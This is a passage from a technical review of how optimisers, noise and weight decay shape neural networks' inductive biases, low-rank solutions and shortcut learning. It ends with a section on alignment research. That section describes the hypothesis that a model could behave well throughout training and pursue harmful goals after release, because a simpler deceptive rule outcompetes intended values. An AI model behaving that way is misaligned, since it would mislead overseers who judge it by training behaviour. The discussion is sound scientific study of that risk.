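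The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the output. Simulations with 5,000 examples, the usual classification loss and full Adam gave the same contrast. Adam's boundary was only slightly better, raising test accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

On images, the team measured simplicity by how often a network agreed with a linear classifier. A two-layer network had to tell zeros from ones and twos, and a small coloured patch in the corner also indicated the class. The team trained with both optimisers to the same loss, then swapped the patch colours in the test images. The SGD network agreed with the linear classifier on 95.5% of these images and classified 66.6% correctly, compared with 84% and 86% for the Adam network. SGD therefore gave the simpler function again, but this time the simpler function was less accurate.

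The same study fine-tuned larger pretrained models on four data sets with misleading cues, and measured accuracy on the group of examples that each model handled worst. On the two text data sets, this accuracy was 67.2% and 69.6% with Adam, compared with 54.4% and 43.7% with SGD. On the two photograph data sets, Adam's gains were 1.5 and 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. The second text result is hard to interpret as evidence about simplicity, because SGD's average accuracy was also about 11 points lower, so SGD may just have trained that model badly.

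### Step size, batch size and noise

Changing the settings of SGD can also change which solutions it reaches. For example, a large learning rate η rules out sharp minima. Near a minimum, a full-batch step multiplies the distance to it by 1 − ηk along a direction of curvature k, as in linear regression, so the distance shrinks only if k is below 2/η. With η = 0.1, training can't settle at a minimum where the curvature is above 20 in even one direction.

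SAM tightens this limit. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, derive an effective curvature of

k + (ρ/α)k²

where α is a constant that stands in for the length of the gradient. With η = 0.1 and ρ/α = 0.1, the highest curvature at which SAM can settle is 10 instead of 20.

Small batches add a further condition, which Chang and Khanna take from earlier work. With n examples and batches of b, SGD moves away from a minimum with a top curvature of k₁ if

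ηk₁ ≥ σ / √(n/b − 1)

The coherence σ measures how much the losses of different examples curve along the same weight directions. With 1,000 examples, reducing the batch size from 100 to 10 lowers the stability threshold by a factor of 3.3, so fewer minima remain stable. Chang and Khanna also prove that adding random noise unrelated to the data leaves this threshold unchanged and only speeds up escape from minima that were already unstable.

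They argue that the condition favours simple functions. If a network memorises each example with its own hidden unit, the examples share no weight directions and coherence is low. If the examples share units, coherence is high, and for the same k₁ the minimum stays stable at larger step sizes. The weak point is the assumption that k₁ stays the same. In the family of solutions they construct, coherence and k₁ both roughly halve with each extra input that the hidden units tell apart, and the two changes cancel in the condition. The analysis therefore explains a preference for flat minima better than it explains a preference for few features.

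Their experiment found a small effect. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on the product of two binary inputs and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance in its hidden features. The average was 6.17 for SGD, 6.2 for SAM with ρ = 0.01, and 5.6 for SAM with ρ = 0.1. SAM's features were slightly simpler at the largest ρ, but these figures do not show whether that improved accuracy. Coherence fell by half, from 134 to 66, although the theory suggested SAM would favour coherent solutions.

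Gradient noise does not seem essential to the bias, since Neyshabur and colleagues, and later Pakman and colleagues, saw little benefit from small batches. In the synthetic task with three clusters, Adam's boundary was straighter with batches of 50 than with the full batch, but still more bent than SGD's.

### Weight decay

Any low rank that weight decay causes is the result of an explicit penalty, even when it appears alongside an implicit bias. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Rank Collapse*, start from the observation that at a point where training with weight decay λ comes to rest, each weight matrix W satisfies

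λW = −∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss without the penalty. One example contributes a matrix of rank 1 to this gradient, so K distinct examples contribute a rank of at most K. If the training set consisted of many copies of ten examples, every weight matrix would have a rank of at most 10.

Their main theorem extends this to examples that form K loose clusters. The distance from W to the nearest matrix of rank K or less is at most

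(M/λ) · V

where V is the average squared distance of the examples from their cluster centres, measured at an earlier layer with the labels included, and M depends on how sharply the gradient varies between examples. The bound covers nonlinear networks of any depth. It becomes useless as λ goes to zero, so it gives no support to a low-rank bias without weight decay.

After neural collapse, the hidden features of a ten-class problem form ten tight clusters, and the layers that follow must have a rank close to 10 or less. We can infer little from this about the number of input directions, because only the first layer's rank limits that number. The same argument would apply to the first layer only if the raw inputs formed tight clusters, and photographs of the same class do not.

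Zangrando and colleagues also discuss an earlier bound on rank by Galanti and colleagues, based on batch size. Weight decay gradually erases the initial weights, leaving a sum of recent gradients, each with a rank of at most the batch size. This limits the weights' rank only if the batches are tiny and the decay is strong. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, the initial weights take about 92,000 steps to shrink to 1% of their size, and the gradients from that many steps can easily add up to full rank.

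### Why paths in prediction space looked alike

These differences between optimisers are compatible with the finding of Mao and colleagues that networks trained with different optimisers lie on the same low-dimensional manifold, because the manifold describes only outputs on ordinary images. In the task with the extra pixel, a network that reads the digit and one that reads the pixel give nearly the same outputs on ordinary images, so their points on the manifold almost coincide. Their outputs differ substantially only on images where the digit and the pixel disagree. Likewise, the two routing networks agreed on all 14 training pairings and differed on the other 35.

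The manifold result is still evidence about the training path, since the optimisers could have fitted the same images in very different orders and apparently did not. It doesn't cover Muon, which first appeared in 2024, a year after the experiment. Computing the same embedding on images with conflicting features would show whether optimisers that look alike on CIFAR-10 produce different functions.

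### How far the theory carries over

Developers usually train large models with Adam-type methods or Muon, while most theorems about low rank concern plain gradient descent. Results about the architecture alone, such as the bias of random networks, do not depend on the optimiser, and neither do the positions of saddles, which are properties of the loss. But Adam and Muon rescale small gradients, so they can leave saddles much sooner than gradient descent does. Predictions about plateaus, and about one mode finishing before the next begins, are therefore the least likely to carry over to these optimisers.

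Adam-type training can still favour low rank to some extent. The transformer that learned modular addition with AdamW had attention weights of much lower rank than a typical fit. Muon's bias depends on how it is implemented. In linear classification the weights grow without limit, so only their final direction matters. If the single training example is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, gradient descent ends with diagonal weights in the same 2-to-1 ratio, while spectral gradient descent ends with equal diagonal weights.

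Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that Muon, as used in practice, ends at the gradient-descent solution. Muon divides the gradient by its length plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁷, to avoid dividing by zero. It then applies a polynomial five times to make the singular values roughly equal. Once the gradient is far smaller than the constant, these steps only multiply it by a fixed number, so Muon becomes gradient descent with a different learning rate.

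This supports the theory less than it seems to. The polynomial multiplies very small singular values by about 485, so the two methods match only after the gradient falls well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For inputs of length 1 and the usual classification loss, the proof also requires a learning rate below 10⁻⁹. Without the constant, the five iterations overshoot, and in the example above they make the step in the weaker direction 1.3 to 1.8 times as large as the step in the stronger one. The theorem covers only linear models trained on all the examples at once.

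Nobody has yet run the decisive comparison between optimisers on a large language model. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that researchers don't know how to train with plain SGD at that scale because it is too unstable, so there is no gradient-descent baseline for measuring what Adam or Muon changes.

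## Does low dimension explain good generalisation, or cause shortcuts?

SGD's bias towards low rank helped one network translate between pairings of sources it had never seen, but its bias towards straight boundaries made another network rely on a misleading patch of colour. Theories of generalisation give reasons to expect either outcome, depending on how the favoured directions relate to the task.

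### Bounds from constrained weight directions

The main argument that low dimension helps comes from PAC-Bayes theory. The theory covers a slightly random network, which draws its weights afresh for each prediction from a distribution Q centred on the trained weights. It compares Q with a prior P, a distribution over weights that the analyst chooses before seeing the data. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, start from a standard theorem of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

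test error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q, P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)))

where n is the number of training examples and KL(Q, P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P.

If P and Q are both normal, each weight direction adds separately to the divergence. In directions where moving the weights does not worsen the fit, Q can be as wide as P, and only the distance training has moved the weights adds to the divergence. Where the data constrain the weights, Q has to be narrow. Making Q 100 times narrower than P in one direction adds about 4.1. With 60,000 examples, 2,500 such directions would give a bound of about 0.29 on the gap between training and test error. With 800,000 such directions the bound would be about 5, which is uninformative because the gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1.

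Real networks can have a similarly small number of constrained directions. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari count a direction if its Hessian eigenvalue is at least ε/(2(n − 1)), where 1/ε is the variance of the prior. A fully connected MNIST network with about 800,000 weights had roughly 2,500 such directions, or 0.3% of the total, and the bound on its test error was 32%. This bound is informative but very loose, since a smaller fully connected network that Chen and colleagues trained on MNIST misclassified only 2.4% of new images.

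Having more weights than data does not by itself make such a bound useful. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) derives a related bound that counts a direction only if it affects the network's outputs on the training set. The number of these directions is at most the number of outputs times the number of examples. For ten outputs and 60,000 images, this limit is 600,000, not much below 800,000. The bound becomes small only if most of the corresponding eigenvalues are also tiny.

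Yang, Mao and Chaudhari argue that most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are tiny because the data are sloppy, meaning that the eigenvalues of the inputs' correlation matrix fall rapidly. One of their theorems limits the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues to a multiple of the total variance of the inputs. This doesn't explain fast decay, since a flat spectrum and a steep one can have the same total. Another theorem concerns the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly predictions respond to the weights. It states that a layer's part of this matrix has rapidly falling eigenvalues if the correlation matrix of the layer's inputs does. The first layer's inputs are the data, but later layers take in hidden features, whose spectrum can change during training.

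The experiments also support a link with generalisation. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained on inputs without spectral decay lacked the wide spread of Hessian and Fisher eigenvalues, and generalised poorly. Mao and colleagues, however, found low-dimensional training manifolds for inputs with and without spectral decay, on both training and test examples. The two sets of experiments differ in other ways besides what they measured, but they suggest that constrained weight directions are a better guide to generalisation than dimension in prediction space.

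The labels, as well as sloppy inputs, affect the number of constrained directions. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) reports an experiment on an image classifier with about 270,000 weights. After the researchers shuffled the labels, the network could still fit the training set, but the number of moderate and large Fisher eigenvalues grew during training, even though the images, and so their spectrum, had not changed. Memorising random labels evidently constrains more of the weights than learning real ones, and the PAC-Bayes argument depends on this difference.

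Smooth functions can also produce fast decay, even when the input is a single number and so has no spectrum. Mao and colleagues show this with a function whose Taylor series converges well beyond the range of the data. The coefficient of xᵏ is then at most c/Rᵏ, for some constant c and some R above 1. If R = 2, the bound on the coefficient of x¹⁰ is about a thousandth of the bound on the constant term, so changing the weights can't alter the coefficients of high powers much. Some of the decay that seems to come from the data may therefore come from the architecture.

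A small count is not necessary for good generalisation either. The Hessian depends on the scaling of the weights, so two networks can have different bounds and the same test error. Wilson also notes that flatter solutions need not generalise better.

### One spectrum, two targets

The PAC-Bayes bound includes the training error, so a network with few constrained directions still has a poor guarantee if it can't fit the target. Low dimension helps only when the favoured directions contain most of the target. Unlike the kernel count, the effective span dimension of Huang and colleagues takes this into account.

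Suppose a method keeps the k strongest modes of a kernel and discards the rest. Each mode it keeps adds the noise variance σ² to the expected error, and each mode it discards adds the squared size of the target's component in that mode. The effective span dimension K is the value of k at which the error from noise and the error from missing signal roughly balance. Huang and colleagues prove that the best choice of k gives an expected error between (K − 1)σ² and 2Kσ².

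For example, take a kernel with 200 modes and a target of squared size 1, divided equally among five of them. With 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, σ² is 0.001. If the target lies in the five strongest modes, K is 5 and the error is 0.005. If it lies in the five weakest instead, with the eigenvalues unchanged, the method has to keep all 200 modes to capture it, so K is 200 and the error is 0.2. Reducing that error to 0.005 would take 40,000 examples.

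A method that does not follow the order of the eigenvalues can do better on some targets. In the second case, each of the five components is about 14 times the typical size of the noise, so a method could use the data to identify which modes matter.

Gradient flow can use this if the model learns its eigenvalues. Huang and colleagues write the coefficient of each mode as a product aβ, where a starts at the square root of the mode's eigenvalue and β starts at zero. The learned eigenvalue is a². Because a² − β² stays constant during training, fitting a large component makes both factors large. Suppose the eigenvalues in the example are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. As the model fits the data, the learned eigenvalues of the five weakest modes rise from about 0.005 to about 0.45, overtaking those of every irrelevant mode except the first two, so the effective span dimension falls from 200 to 7.

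The general theorem shows only that, under certain conditions, the effective span dimension at a particular stopping time is no higher than it was earlier in training. The conditions include a clear gap between the strong and weak components of the target, and initial eigenvalues that are not too small in the strong modes. The theorem also covers only training in which the eigenvalues change and the patterns stay fixed.

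In simulations, the effective span dimension fell most when the target and spectrum started badly misaligned, and hardly changed when they already matched. Models with more factors in the product improved later but reached lower values. In another simulation, presented at ICML in 2026, Huang and colleagues trained a four-layer linear network whose patterns could also change. Its effective span dimension and error both fell during training. This is some evidence that feature learning helps by moving the target into the favoured directions, rather than by making the spectrum steeper.

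Alignment also matters for functions that depend on few input directions. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2024), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, define effective dimension as the inputs' total variance divided by their average variance along the directions the target uses. They prove that a two-layer network needs a number of examples almost proportional to this ratio. The result holds for any function of those directions that doesn't change too steeply. An earlier guarantee for such functions required a number of examples that grew as d^((k+3)/2), where d is the number of inputs and k the number of relevant directions.

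If 1,000 inputs have equal variances, the ratio is 1,000 for every target. If the variances fall geometrically with c = 0.5, the ratio is 2.5 for a function of the strongest direction, 229 for a function of the tenth and about 34,000 for a function of the twentieth. From the thirteenth direction on, the guarantee requires more data for sloppy inputs than for inputs with equal variances. Sloppy data therefore make some functions of one direction far easier to learn and others far harder.

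The training method in this theorem is gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise, so the result does not depend on implicit bias alone. The theorem guarantees that the data contain enough information and that this method can eventually extract it. However, the running time may grow exponentially with the effective dimension, so the method could be far too slow in practice when that dimension is large.

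### Networks that use only the simplest feature

A network can learn a low-dimensional function that fits the task and still fail later if the function relies on a feature that stops predicting the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets to test which features a network learns to use when several would work.

In one data set, each example has 50 features. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 also determines the class, but its values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so a classifier using it needs four thresholds. The team counted a feature as simpler if the boundary it requires has fewer straight pieces. They also rotated the data at random so that no feature corresponded to a single input.

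To test which features a trained network used, they scrambled features by swapping their values between examples, much as Morwani and colleagues later did. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the network's performance to chance, a score of 0.5 where 1 is perfect. Scrambling all 49 complex features left the score at 1 and barely changed the network's raw outputs. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. When they removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

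The networks also relied on the simple feature when it was the worse predictor. In another data set, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, gave 100%. Six fully connected networks were 94% to 95% accurate on new examples, but only about 50% accurate when the simple feature was scrambled. They classified at least 98% of their training examples correctly, so they had presumably memorised most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong instead of learning a complex feature. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. More data might have helped, since networks in other experiments switched from shortcuts to complex features as their training sets grew.

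Shah and colleagues prove a version of this result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The data have one threshold feature, one feature with three bands, and many inputs of pure noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the network's weights on the threshold feature are larger than those on the banded feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The theorem does not cover longer training, so the evidence that the preference for the threshold feature lasts comes from the experiments.

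These results are only partly about dimension. A threshold and a set of bands both depend on one input direction, so a preference for few directions can't explain why the networks learned the threshold rather than the bands. It could explain why they used one feature instead of combining all 50. Combining them would have made the networks harder to fool, because an attacker would have had to change many features. In the trained networks, a small change to the simple feature was enough. The team looked for a single small change to the input that would fool a network on many examples, and 99.6% of the change they found lay along the simple feature.

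Shah and colleagues suggest that misleading cues in real data, such as the background of a photograph, tend to be simple, which would explain why networks so often rely on them. This is a conjecture, because they built all their data sets so that the simplest feature was known in advance. In their image experiment, they joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, and four large image classifiers relied on the digits, which were the simpler feature.

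### When a stronger bias helps

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the strength of the simplicity bias in CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. In CLIP models with a residual network, they replaced the ReLU units with smoother ones. In models with a vision transformer, they rescaled the layers that normalise the hidden features. They measured simplicity as the ratio of the output's response to coarse patterns in an image to its response to fine ones. Smoother units raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.39 in a 50-layer network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

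The table gives that network's accuracy with standard and smoother units. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer sets of test images for the same ten classes. The last two rows give its accuracy on images that an attacker has altered slightly, using the network's gradient, to cause mistakes.

| Test | Standard units | Smoother units |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.2% | 92.3% |
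| CIFAR-10.2 | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Single-step attack (FGSM) | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| Repeated attack (PGD) | 41.2% | 26.6% |

The stronger bias slightly improved accuracy on new photographs but considerably reduced it under attack. Weakening the vision transformer's bias had the opposite effect, raising its accuracy under the repeated attack from 21.7% to 32.5% and lowering its accuracy on ordinary images by 0.4 percentage points.

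The best strength for the bias also depended on the task. On photographs from wildlife cameras, which have finer detail than CIFAR-10, the residual networks did best with only slightly smoother units, and the transformer did best with a weaker bias than it started with. When Chang and colleagues tested the 50-layer network on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images, average accuracy rose from 79.7% to 81.3% with moderate smoothing but fell to 78.6% with stronger smoothing.

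The gains on new photographs do not necessarily contradict Shah and colleagues, who expected simplicity bias to hurt when the data change. Scrambling a feature deliberately breaks a shortcut, but the newer CIFAR images were not designed to do this. The gains are also small, and come from choosing the best of several settings after seeing the results. Since the study measures coarse and fine patterns, it gives no direct evidence about the number of input directions.

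Paren's parity experiments, published in October 2026, allow a more controlled comparison because Paren sets each feature's difficulty and reliability separately. Each feature is again the parity of an unknown half of a string of bits, and longer strings make the feature harder to learn. Paren makes a feature less reliable by flipping the label on a fixed share of the examples.

A simplicity bias clearly helps in the cleanest version of the task. Transformers and fully connected networks both learned the rule perfectly from 8,000 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings. Many other functions fit those 8,000 examples, including a lookup table, but the networks learned the one that also works on the remaining strings.

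Once Paren added noise, transformers coped better with wrong labels than fully connected networks, which tended to memorise them. But transformers had more trouble with long strings, and the difference grew with more data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and used weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

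Paren also combined five weak features, each agreeing with the label 60% of the time, with one strong feature that always agreed with it. Both architectures fitted nearly all of 8,000 training examples, but in most cases they failed to use the strong feature if it had ten or more bits. With new examples at every step, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse and sometimes learned almost nothing.

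A preference for few inputs does not explain this failure, because the networks missed the rule that depends on fewer inputs. The strong feature with ten bits depends on five inputs, while five weak features of four bits each depend on ten inputs in total. The networks missed the strong feature because it was harder to find. In these experiments, "simple" means easy for gradient-based training to detect, and the rule that is easier to detect can have the higher dimension.

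### What alignment researchers infer

AI alignment researchers, who try to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, are interested in these preferences because training can't cover every situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, that training data determine a model's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs, and that elsewhere the behaviour depends more on the model's inductive biases than on its training loss. The worst case, in the institute's view, is a model that behaves well throughout training and pursues harmful goals after release.

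The institute presents the connection as a research problem. It asks which optimisers and architectures favour helpful or deceptive behaviour, and whether a few large-scale quantities could predict the result of training. It lists the effective dimension of a model's internal representations as one candidate quantity.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe how a preference for simplicity could defeat even a perfect specification. Suppose the intended behaviour fits the data best, but a simpler behaviour fits almost as well. In Bayesian inference, which weighs solutions by how probable the data make them, the simpler one remains more probable as long as

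n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ

where n is the number of examples, Δℓ is its extra loss per example, and Δλ is the difference in learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity. In a well-behaved statistical model, the learning coefficient is half the number of constrained weight directions. If the simpler solution has 100 fewer constrained directions and an extra loss of 0.01, it wins until there are about 54,500 examples.

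Enough data would therefore favour the intended behaviour, but no one knows in advance how much is enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect human values to be especially vulnerable to shortcuts, because they involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A rule of thumb that satisfies the specification on most training inputs could be much simpler than the values.

The formula applies to Bayesian inference, and SGD does not necessarily find the most probable solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues with small transformers as evidence that training can behave similarly. The transformers first approached a solution with a low learning coefficient and later moved to one with a higher coefficient, much as the formula predicts for a growing data set. But this move away from simplicity made the model worse, because it replaced a solution that generalised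 with one that relied on memorisation.

One objection is that developers have improved alignment by trial and error, without a theory of this kind. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to dangerous pressures and temperatures. They also accept that the necessary understanding may be out of reach.

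The experiments with shortcuts support the premise of both arguments. Shah and colleagues' networks classified ordinary test data perfectly but did no better than chance after one feature was changed, and ordinary testing could not have revealed which feature they relied on. Extending these results from features to goals is a much larger step. Shah and colleagues could predict what their networks would learn because they had built the data and knew which feature was simplest. No one has a comparable measure of simplicity for honest and deceptive behaviour in a language model, whether by counting constrained weight directions or anything else, so these results don't indicate which one a simplicity bias would favour.
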